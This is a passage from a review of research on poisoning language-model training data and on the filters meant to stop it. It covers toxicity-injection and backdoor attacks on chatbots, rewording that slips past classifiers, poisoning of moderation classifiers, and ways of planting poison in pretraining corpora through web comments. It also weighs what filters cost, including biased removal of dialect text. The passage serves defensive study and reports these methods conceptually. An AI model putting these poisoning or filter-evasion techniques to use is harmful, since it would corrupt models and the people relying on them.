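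Even a whole sentence may not show whether a reclaimed slur is abusive. A word that is an insult from a stranger can be a friendly greeting between members of the group it refers to. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held design workshops with 18 people, including moderators, experts on online hate and people who regretted toxic messages they had sent. They conclude that judging a message can require knowledge of the relationship between the people talking and of a group's history of oppression. A training set usually contains only the text. Mistaking friendly uses for abuse does more damage when a rule excludes whole users, since all the other messages from someone who often uses the word with friends will be removed too.

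Respelled words get past a list of banned words, just as "Vi@gra" got past spam filters. The defender can reverse common substitutions before checking the text, but must keep up with new ones. Respelled abuse is still harmful, because a chatbot that learns the altered word will repeat it to people who can read it.

The hardest case is a demeaning claim in polite words, such as "Women are happier in supporting roles, so it's kinder not to promote them." A word list has nothing to match, and a pattern list would need a pattern for this particular claim. A classifier could in principle recognise it, but its training data may contain few examples. Of the 4,000 English tweets used to train the classifier in *Hateminers* (2018), annotators marked 1,785 as misogynous, putting 1,014 of those under "discredit" and only 179 under stereotypes and objectification. That category made up 10 percent of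 the misogynous tweets in the training set but 26 percent in the test set, so the proportions can differ a good deal even within one project.

### Filters against a flood of abuse

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a chatbot retrains on conversations with abusive users. Their two chatbots were DD-BART, a small language model they had trained on everyday dialogue, and BlenderBot, which Facebook researchers had trained on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

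Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and the attacker's software joined some of the conversations. The two victim chatbots trained only on what their users wrote, so the attacker could not edit the victims' own lines. The poisoning rate is the share of all conversations that the attacker joined.

At 1 percent, both victim models almost always stayed polite to polite users, but DD-BART gave toxic replies to up to 14 percent of toxic messages. At 30 percent, the worst attack made DD-BART reply abusively to 22 percent of polite messages and 61 percent of toxic ones. Under the same attack, BlenderBot replied abusively to 8 percent of polite messages and 40 percent of toxic ones. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's earlier training on empathetic conversations made it more resistant. The most damaging abuse usually came from chatbots that could fit it to the conversation, while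 abusive tweets inserted at random tended to do less damage.

They then tried four defences, all using a toxicity classifier. Two removed toxic examples before training, one with the researchers' own classifier and one with Perspective. The third used the researchers' classifier to filter both the training data and the chatbot's possible replies. The fourth kept the toxic examples but labelled every training reply as toxic or clean, then asked the trained chatbot for clean replies.

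The table shows the percentage of toxic messages that got a toxic reply when the attacker took part in 30 percent of conversations. In the "reworded" columns, the attacker replaced words with synonyms until a different classifier, Detoxify, passed the message. The attacker had no access to the defender's classifier.

| Defence | DD-BART | DD-BART, reworded | BlenderBot | BlenderBot, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
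| None | 60.5 | 56.8 | 40.1 | 33.8 |
| Filter before training | 5.9 | 36.7 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| Perspective before training | 10.9 | 31.0 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Filter before training and on replies | 5.4 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Toxic and clean marks | 6.6 | 33.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 |

Without rewording, all four defences worked well, but the test favoured the researchers' own filter. They had trained the attacker's chatbot on Reddit comments that this filter rated as more than 99 percent toxic, and they also used the filter to judge the victims' replies. It's therefore not surprising that it caught 97 percent of the poison aimed at DD-BART. When they trained the filter only on insults, its detection rate fell to 70 percent for DD-BART and from 96 to 60 percent for BlenderBot. Perspective was a more independent test, but it caught only 17 percent of the poison at the recommended cut-off of 0.9, so the researchers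 lowered the cut-off to 0.5.

Backdoors were easier to stop when the attacker didn't reword the poisoned messages. With a trigger word in the input, DD-BART gave a toxic reply 90 percent of the time without a defence and almost never after filtering. The filter only had to remove enough poisoned examples to keep the model from learning to associate the trigger with abuse. When the messages were reworded, filtering before training reduced the attack's success rate only from 62 to 47 percent. The same filter limited a reworded backdoor in BlenderBot to a 3 percent success rate, because few of the reworded messages got past it.

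These experiments used simulated users and small models, so the percentages may not apply to a public chatbot today. But attackers have a more general advantage, because they can switch to another kind of toxic language when a filter targets one, as project leader Bimal Viswanath told Virginia Tech. He suggested looking for abrupt changes in topic or tone instead of particular words. That could catch abusive tweets inserted at random, but it would probably be less effective against abuse that fits the conversation.

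### Replacing bad replies instead of dropping them

The same group later tested a larger model and subtler poison in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), which they presented at a security conference in June 2026. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. In one test, 10 percent of the whole training set was poison, much of it containing no swearing. The poisoned replies agreed with an abusive remark, expressed a biased opinion about a person or group, or ignored signs of distress.

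They compared Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and their own classifier, which asked a safety-trained Llama model whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. Perspective detected 51 percent of the biased opinions and 20 percent of the replies that ignored distress. OpenAI's service detected 84 and 37 percent.

The share of toxic messages that got a toxic reply was 13.1% after training on clean data and 59.6% after training on the poisoned set without a defence (next table).

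| Filter | Drop flagged examples | Replace flagged replies | Replace replies and train on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own Llama classifier | 44.1 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 53.0 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| Perspective | 51.7 | 16.9 | 7.7 |

Dropping the flagged examples barely helped. Dropping them worked better when the poison was openly offensive, but even the best filter reduced toxic replies from 51 to 28 percent, compared with 9 percent after clean training. One likely reason is that the ordinary training conversations were all polite, so the poison that the filter missed provided almost the only examples of how to respond to abuse.

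Replacing the replies fills this gap. The defender keeps the message before each flagged reply, uses a safety-trained model to write a kind answer to it, and trains the chatbot on that answer. Preference training also uses the toxic reply. For each message, it adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the kind answer more likely and the toxic one less likely. The chatbot can apply what it learns from these pairs to abuse that the filter missed.

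The new method held up fairly well against attacks. Text designed to fool the Llama classifier reduced the share of poison it caught by 52 percentage points, but only 7.9 percent of toxic messages then got a toxic reply. Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the 2023 rewording attack on DD-BART. Toxic messages got a toxic reply 54.8 percent of the time without a defence, 18.1 percent with the filter applied both before training and to replies, and 0.6 percent with the new method.

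They claim that the method works even when the filter has extreme gaps, such as catching only 15 percent of one kind of toxicity. That was true for biased opinions and ignored distress, but for agreement with abuse, the most common kind, the toxic reply rate was still 46 percent. All these rates are probably too low, because the classifier that judged the replies was tuned to avoid false alarms and recognised only about 60 percent of toxic examples in its own tests.

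### When the rule has to govern labels

A classifier that detects misogyny must learn from misogynous text, so a rule against such text would remove the training examples it most needs. *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (Petrak and Krenn, 2022) describes a classifier built for an Austrian newspaper whose readers post 20,000 to 50,000 comments a day. The newspaper's moderators helped label 6,600 comments for its training data on a five-level scale of misogyny. In the *Hateminers* training set, a ban on sexist language would remove 45 percent of the tweets.

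The rule has to apply to the label instead. If x is a comment and y its label, the defender can

reject (x, y) if f(x) ≥ c and y = "acceptable"

A rule that checks each comment's label against a score f keeps an abusive comment labelled "misogynous" and rejects the same comment labelled "acceptable". The defender needs f to be reliable, but anyone who already had a reliable score wouldn't need to train a new classifier. A word list can still catch the most obvious false labels, and people can check the doubtful ones.

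Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for a way to check labels without a ready-made score. At Meta, they studied a classifier that learns from messages that users send and label "safe" or "unsafe". Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the data came from simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

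The researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. One method then removed every message whose label disagreed with the prediction, and another removed every user with too many disagreements. A third removed the worst users first and then any suspicious messages from the remaining users.

The case for judging users instead of single messages is mainly statistical. Suppose the model's predictions differ from 70 percent of wrong labels and 20 percent of correct ones. Removing every mismatched message would leave 30 percent of the wrong labels and discard 20 percent of the correct ones. Over ten messages, a troll with eight wrong labels averages six mismatches, and an honest user averages two. If the model's errors are independent, excluding every user with at least five mismatches removes about 86 percent of such trolls and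 only 3 percent of honest users.

The table gives error rates on clean test messages, in percent, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. The "hard cases" column is for trolls who sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, often without any swearing, and marked them all as safe.

| Removal | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Hard cases marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
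| None | 31 | 21 | 21 |
| By message | 19 | 20 | 31 |
| By user | 23 | 20 | 38 |
| By user, then by message | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Perfect removal | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Against ordinary trolls, removing whole users worked less well than removing individual messages. It also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave, a significant loss in a training set of only 200 messages. The combined method did best, although only 54 percent of the examples it removed had wrong labels. With no trolls, it raised the error from 4 to 5 percent.

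All three methods failed on the hard cases and left the classifier worse than if the researchers had removed nothing. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had little basis for labelling them differently from the trolls. This is a serious weakness because a chatbot that learns directly from its conversations has no "unsafe" labels, so every message in effect counts as safe.

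Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler form of user-level scoring on 527 messages from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a later version of the chatbot. They combined each message's score from an existing safety classifier with the average score of the same user's other messages. The combined score detected bad messages better than the message's score alone, but they didn't retrain a chatbot on the remaining messages. Weeks and colleagues didn't test user-level defences, so neither project shows how well excluding users protects a chatbot from toxicity injection.

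### Poisoning the classifier that does the filtering

An attacker can mislead a misogyny classifier without putting false labels on new text. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the classifier to pass one particular misogynistic comment. The attacker searches the existing training data for examples that push the classifier towards the wrong answer on that comment, then adds copies or paraphrases of them to the data.

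In tests on two data sets, Enneifer and colleagues found that a small share of added examples may be enough for the attack to work, and that the classifier worked almost as well as before on other comments. The attack also carried over to other models. It uses no trigger phrase that a pattern list could match, and each added example copies or closely resembles one already in the training data. If the original labels were correct, a rule about labels would accept the copies too. Deleting duplicates removes the exact copies but not the paraphrases.

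A poisoned classifier is a bigger problem if someone uses it to clean training data for another model, such as a chatbot. An attacker could first teach the classifier to pass a certain kind of comment and then send such comments to the chatbot. Enneifer and colleagues targeted single comments in moderation, so their results don't show how much poison it would take to get many such comments through. Attackers can also cause the opposite mistake. Warner and colleagues give the example of people who supply so much data that a detector starts to classify harmless speech as toxic. A defender who filtered with that detector would delete good data.

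A classifier is a fixed rule only until its makers update it, which they have to do now and then because abusive language changes. If the new training examples come from the public, attackers can influence the rule.

### Associations that remain after the pattern is gone

A rule may remove every sentence that states a prejudice and still leave the prejudice in the data. Researchers have studied this most closely in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so embeddings trained on ordinary text place "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he".

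One way to correct this is to find the direction g that runs from "he" to "she", scaled to length 1, and subtract each word's share of it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose the first number in each list measures position along g, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" at (0.5, 0.8) and "engineer" at (−0.5, −0.7). The subtraction moves them to (0, 0.8), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.7). None of them is now closer to "he" or "she" along g, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer".

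Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that this happens with real embeddings. They took 5,000 words that had been strongly associated with men or women and trained a classifier on the corrected embeddings of 1,000 of them. The classifier identified the original association of the other 4,000 with about 89 percent accuracy, and with about 97 percent accuracy for embeddings that other researchers had corrected during training. Gonen and Goldberg tested changes to embeddings, not to the text behind them, so the result applies to data filters only by analogy, but the cause is likely to be similar. If a defender deletes "nurses are women" and keeps thousands of stories in which the nurse is a woman, a model can still learn the association.

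This evidence, like most other research on cleaning up language models, is about ordinary bias that nobody planted. UC San Diego reports that researchers taught one model to produce toxic text, then trained a second to avoid what the first ranked highly. This reduced toxicity by as much as 23 percent, but the second model also began to avoid talking about under-represented groups. Unlike people whose writing contains ordinary bias, attackers change their wording to get past a new filter, as in the rewording attacks on the chatbots.

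An attacker who knows the rules can also plant a sexist association without stating it. They could submit thousands of short stories about engineers, half women and half men, in which the women's bridges always collapse and the men's never do. The stories would contain no slurs and no sentences saying "women can't", and "he" and "she" would appear equally often. A toxicity classifier would probably score each story as harmless, and if the attacker used a new account for each one, no account would have a suspicious record.

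## The good data that filters remove

A stricter filter might catch stories like these, but it would also remove more clean writing. When poison is rare, almost everything a filter removes is clean, even if the filter makes few mistakes.

### What a filter removes when poison is rare

Suppose a corpus of 100 million web documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a number taken from experiments described in the next section. A filter that removes 90 percent of the poisoned documents and 1 percent of the clean ones would remove 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. About 0.02 percent of the documents it removed would be poisoned.

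On a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, the same filter would remove 225 poisoned examples and about 98 clean ones, so 70 percent of what it removed would be poison. That share is much higher than on the web corpus because poison makes up more of the data. For even half of what the filter removed from the web corpus to be poison, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 444,000.

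Checking the removed documents by hand isn't practical either. At one minute each, a million documents would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

The filter also leaves 25 poisoned documents in the corpus. If the attacker plants 2,500 similar documents instead of 250, about 250 get through, the same number as in the original attack with no filter. The attacker has to write ten times as much text, while the defender loses a million clean documents whether or not anyone attacks.

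Losing a random 1 percent of 100 million clean documents would hardly matter, because the rest would contain much the same material. But filters don't remove documents at random. Suppose 100,000 of the clean documents are in a dialect that gets high outlier scores, and the filter removes 40,000 of them. The overall false positive rate can still be 1 percent, because those 40,000 are only 4 percent of the million clean documents removed. A defender who looked only at the overall rate wouldn't notice that the dialect had lost 40 percent of its documents.

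### Rare examples that a model needs

Unusual examples can be worth more to a model than typical ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, tried to explain why neural networks fit nearly all their training labels, including those of outliers and mislabelled examples. His explanation starts with the long tail found in many data sets, where rare kinds of example together make up a large part of the data. Pictures of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings, and most of these combinations are uncommon.

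In a training set of n bird pictures, some kinds of picture will occur exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1 in n of all bird pictures, a model that learns the example's label will probably do better on later pictures of that kind. This reduces its total error by roughly 1/n, and the gains add up when there are thousands of such kinds. If the kind is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing. But a single example doesn't reveal how common its kind is, so a model can only get the full benefit of the useful examples by fitting the useless ones too.

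Feldman proves a lower limit on the error of any learning method:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency, in the data as a whole, of a kind that has appeared exactly once in training. In one example, he draws 50,000 training examples from 50,000 possible kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is one third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the training examples are then each the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is at least 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15 percent, and a method that doesn't fit the one-off examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

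The same reasoning applies to outlier filters, since a model can't learn from an example the filter removed. But it doesn't justify keeping every wrong label. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, other examples of that kind show what its label should be, and fitting the wrong label can do harm.

The theorem describes a simplified world in which a model may know nothing about a kind of example until it has seen one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far theoretical settings of this type carry over to more typical data sets. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore looked for the effect in real image collections. They measured how strongly a model memorises a training example i:

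mem(i) = Pr[model gives i its label, if trained with i] − Pr[model gives i its label, if trained without i]

A score near 1 means that the model can learn the label only from the example itself. Training separate models without each image would have taken millions of runs, so the researchers trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

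In ImageNet, a larger dataset, about 32 percent of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included mislabelled ones, and one might expect removing those to improve accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image clearly affected the prediction for a test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the training set, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72 to 45 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. The overall figure is the fairer measure, because they had selected the affected test images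 for their dependence on the removed ones. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, such as photographs from the same series, but more than 80 percent of pairs had weaker links and mostly showed similar-looking objects from different sources.

Some of the filters described earlier target these examples. The label check that Ju and colleagues tried on chat messages removes an example if a model trained on other parts of the data predicts a different label. Examples get high memorisation scores for the same reason, so the check will tend to remove useful rare examples along with falsely labelled ones.

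A filter that examines a network's internal representations could mistake a mislabelled image for a typical member of its class if the network has memorised the wrong label. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network that had already seen all the data, 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had apparently already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label.

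*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

### Whose writing the word lists remove

Researchers have measured which documents language rules remove. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 copy of the public web and used to train the language model T5. One of C4's filters removed every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, included "sex" as well as slurs.

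Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 8 percent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the tokens, or words and punctuation marks (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed documents were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because every extra word gives a document another chance to match the list.

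The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. The researchers read a sample of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and classed 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

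A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data estimated the most likely dialect of each document. The list used to filter C4 had removed 42 percent of the documents classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. These aren't false positive rates, because the makers of C4 presumably wanted to exclude some of the removed documents. The dialect model may also be less reliable on web pages than on tweets, but the gap between 42 and 6.2 percent is still large.

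African American English makes up only 0.07 percent of the finished corpus. Based on the removal rate, its share would have been roughly 0.11 percent without the bad-word list, so the dialect was already scarce before this filtering. The list removed about 185,000 documents in the dialect, less than 1 percent of all the documents it removed. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists on web text.

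Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that a toxicity classifier can make similar mistakes. They tried four ways of making OpenAI's GPT-2 less toxic. One was to train it further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, which is close to filtering the data. The other three used a classifier or a second language model to influence the output.

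They then measured the models' perplexity on harmless tweets, where higher is worse. One of the output methods roughly doubled perplexity on tweets in White-aligned English but multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with equivalent content, one in White-aligned English and one in African American English. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. At the strongest setting of another output method, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' continuations of the tweets also rated the detoxified models lower when the tweet was in African American English.

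Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups occur unusually often in text labelled toxic. All four methods used such labels, and a data filter trained on them would probably have the same bias.

Some later filters use word lists more carefully. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers and kept only the 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology. The filter flags only documents that contain at least two of these terms. In one version, a classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The whole process used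 less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the language model.

In a corpus of 410 million documents, the list alone removed 8.4 percent, or about 35 million. Adding the second step, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5, reduced this to 0.9 percent, or about 4 million, so roughly eight of every nine flagged documents stayed. A lower threshold would remove more. The classifier still depends on its labels, and toxicity labels may be biased in the way that Xu and colleagues describe.

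Outsiders can also find it hard to check whose writing a company's filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how much. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because the scripts for building it were public.

### Whether to remove toxic text at all

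Even a filter that removed only toxic text might not make a model easier to control. Two studies from 2025 appear to conflict on whether removing harmful material is a good idea. Both concern unwanted content that people had published for their own reasons, rather than planted poison.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs to see toxic text to form a clear internal representation of toxicity. A network has to fit many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

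Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is the direction for one concept, scaled to length 1. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with harmless concepts, suppressing it will damage those too.

To test this on language models, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a fixed amount of C4 plus between 0 and 25 percent of text from 4chan, the message board whose users had targeted Tay. They then steered the models by finding the internal direction for toxicity and pushing the model away from it while it writes. The table compares clean data with 10 percent 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's average score, from 0 to 100, for the models' output on prompts about 13 demographic groups. Perplexity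 on ordinary web text, converted here from the loss they report, shows how much steering reduces general ability.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Perplexity, clean data | Perplexity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 25.3 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. But with weak steering, the model became less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and lost much less of its general ability. Reaching the lowest toxicity score, 2.6, nearly doubled perplexity. With more than 10 percent 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered clean model.

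Including 10 percent 4chan text reduced the toxicity score from 38.9 to 27.5 with preference training, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. Li and colleagues say they give a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data, but a small model and a single source of toxic text are too little evidence for that claim. Their "clean" data was C4, from which the word list had already removed many harmless documents containing offensive words. A model trained on a less heavily filtered corpus might need less 4chan text.

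O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without their biology filter. They tested the models on questions about topics related to biological weapons, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the models saw all four answers at once, the filter that used only the word list reduced the share of correct answers from 43.0 to 35.4 percent. In a harder test, where the models judged each answer separately, the share fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about what guessing would give.

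The average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent. When the classifier reviewed flagged documents in the last stage of training, the average was 57.9 percent. Most of that gain came from one test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The researchers trained every model on the same number of tokens, repeating some of the remaining text to replace what they had removed.

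The word list flagged about 98 percent of the test documents on dangerous topics, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were on those topics. Dangerous topics made up more than a third of the test documents but are a much smaller share of the open web, so a larger part of what the list removed was probably harmless. The small drop in average scores shows that a model can lose millions of such documents without much effect on broad tests. But those tests may hardly cover rare subjects, so the model could still have got worse at them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the removals could affect the model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

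The filtered models were also hard to retrain. After 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, they still resisted relearning it better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they used them well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results appear to conflict because filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Facts about a virus are precise and come from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work them out. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no special knowledge. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words, as the clean version of Olmo did, and removing toxic text may only make it harder to recognise what the model should avoid. This explanation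 fits both sets of results, but it is still a hypothesis because the two teams used different models and measured different things.

Like the biology facts, the link between a backdoor's trigger and the planted behaviour comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents should prevent the model from learning it. But O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of papers from which to learn what to look for, and nobody had reworded the dangerous documents to get past the list. Defenders against poisoning usually lack such examples and face attackers who try to evade the filter.

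## Filtering web text for pretraining

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. Most of those documents come from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers already discard most of what they collect, using a fixed series of filters called a curation pipeline. But they designed these filters to remove badly written, garbled or repeated text, so well-written poison may pass through them.

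### The stages of a curation pipeline

Many pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection of web pages about once a month. Most pipelines then include the same five stages, though their order varies.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe a pipeline for Dolma 3, an open corpus. The pipeline first extracts the main text from each page's HTML and drops menus, buttons and other clutter. A small classifier then estimates the text's language, and the pipeline keeps a page only if its probability of being English is above 0.65.

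The next filters are quality rules, which are data constraints that set limits on a document's length, word length, share of symbols and repetition. One widely used rule, from a set written for the language model Gopher, requires most words to contain at least one letter. The C4 pipeline drops lines that don't end in punctuation. It also applies the word list discussed in the previous section, which is another data constraint.

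A learned quality classifier then scores the remaining text. Developers train it on examples of text they consider good, such as pages that resemble Wikipedia or have educational value. It works much like an outlier filter fitted on trusted data, since documents unlike the chosen examples score low. But an attacker can imitate the style that scores well.

The last stage, which some pipelines run earlier, removes near-duplicates. It compares documents by the short word sequences they contain:

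overlap = number of sequences in both documents / number of sequences in either document

Like an outlier filter, near-duplicate removal compares each document with the others in the data, but it removes those that are too similar instead of too different. Similarity can be measured by the five-word sequences that two pages share. If two pages of 100 words differ in one word near the middle, each has 96 such sequences. They share 91 of the 101 distinct sequences, an overlap of 90 percent. Near-duplicate removal would therefore catch the repeated points that Koh and colleagues used to get past the neighbour score, but it misses paraphrases, which have few five-word sequences in common.

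Developers evaluate pipelines with the same aims. *CuraWeb* (2026) presents a new pipeline and assesses it on text quality, accuracy in discarding poor documents, retention of science and mathematics, and knowledge density. The average quality score rose from 0.300 after an early stage to 0.521 at the end. A fluent document written to mislead a model could do well on all of these measures.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

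Researchers used to describe the attacker's share of pretraining data as a percentage. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage implies that an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

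The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack didn't work with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the same amount of poison was enough, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

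This weakens filters that look for poison as a group. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, 3 percent poison raised the variance in one direction from 1 to about 292. At 0.00016 percent, it would add only 0.016. As the corpus grows, the group becomes harder to detect, but the backdoor stays about as strong.

A fixed count of poisoned documents gives the defender a rough target. If 100 are too few for the attack to work, a filter that removes 60 percent of 250 might stop it, although the attacker can respond by planting more.

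The finding may not hold for every kind of poison. The researchers tested two behaviours in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and both are simple. For the language switch, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. They didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or check whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

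They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real pipeline might have removed many of them, since each one ended in hundreds of random tokens.

### From a web page into the corpus

Graf and colleagues measured how much poison would get through a pipeline if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took archived pages from Common Crawl and replaced the comments with planted questions and answers, about 37 words long on average. They then ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pages that reached that stage.

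| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Quality rules | 28.8% |
| Language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying these figures gives 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, or fewer if they skipped pages without comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The estimate is based on a single pipeline, and some sites may have protections against automated comments that don't show in archived pages.

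The filters removed 94.5 percent of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8 percent of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing the comments, so the pipeline was discarding pages for other reasons. The pipeline filters whole documents, and a short comment changes little about a long page.

An attacker can't use automated advertisements to poison the corpus, because their text is missing from the HTML that Common Crawl stores. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's opinions.

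### Deliberate errors in good form

Some opponents of generative AI already serve bad data to crawlers, the programs that collect web text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested whether data pipelines remove this material. The team, based mainly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, studied one poisoning service and two crawler traps. The service, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can redirect crawlers to it. The traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine, lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time.

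The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 for nonexistent or misused programming functions, false claims and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5 percent of the code samples and 69.6 percent of the text samples. One code sample saved an empty value when it had data and tried to save the data when it had none.

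The filters for StarCoder2, a language model for programming, remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. They kept 93.6 percent of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0 percent of raw code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2 percent were defective, nearly the same proportion as before filtering. Nearly all the code was syntactically valid, and the filters don't check whether a program does what it should.

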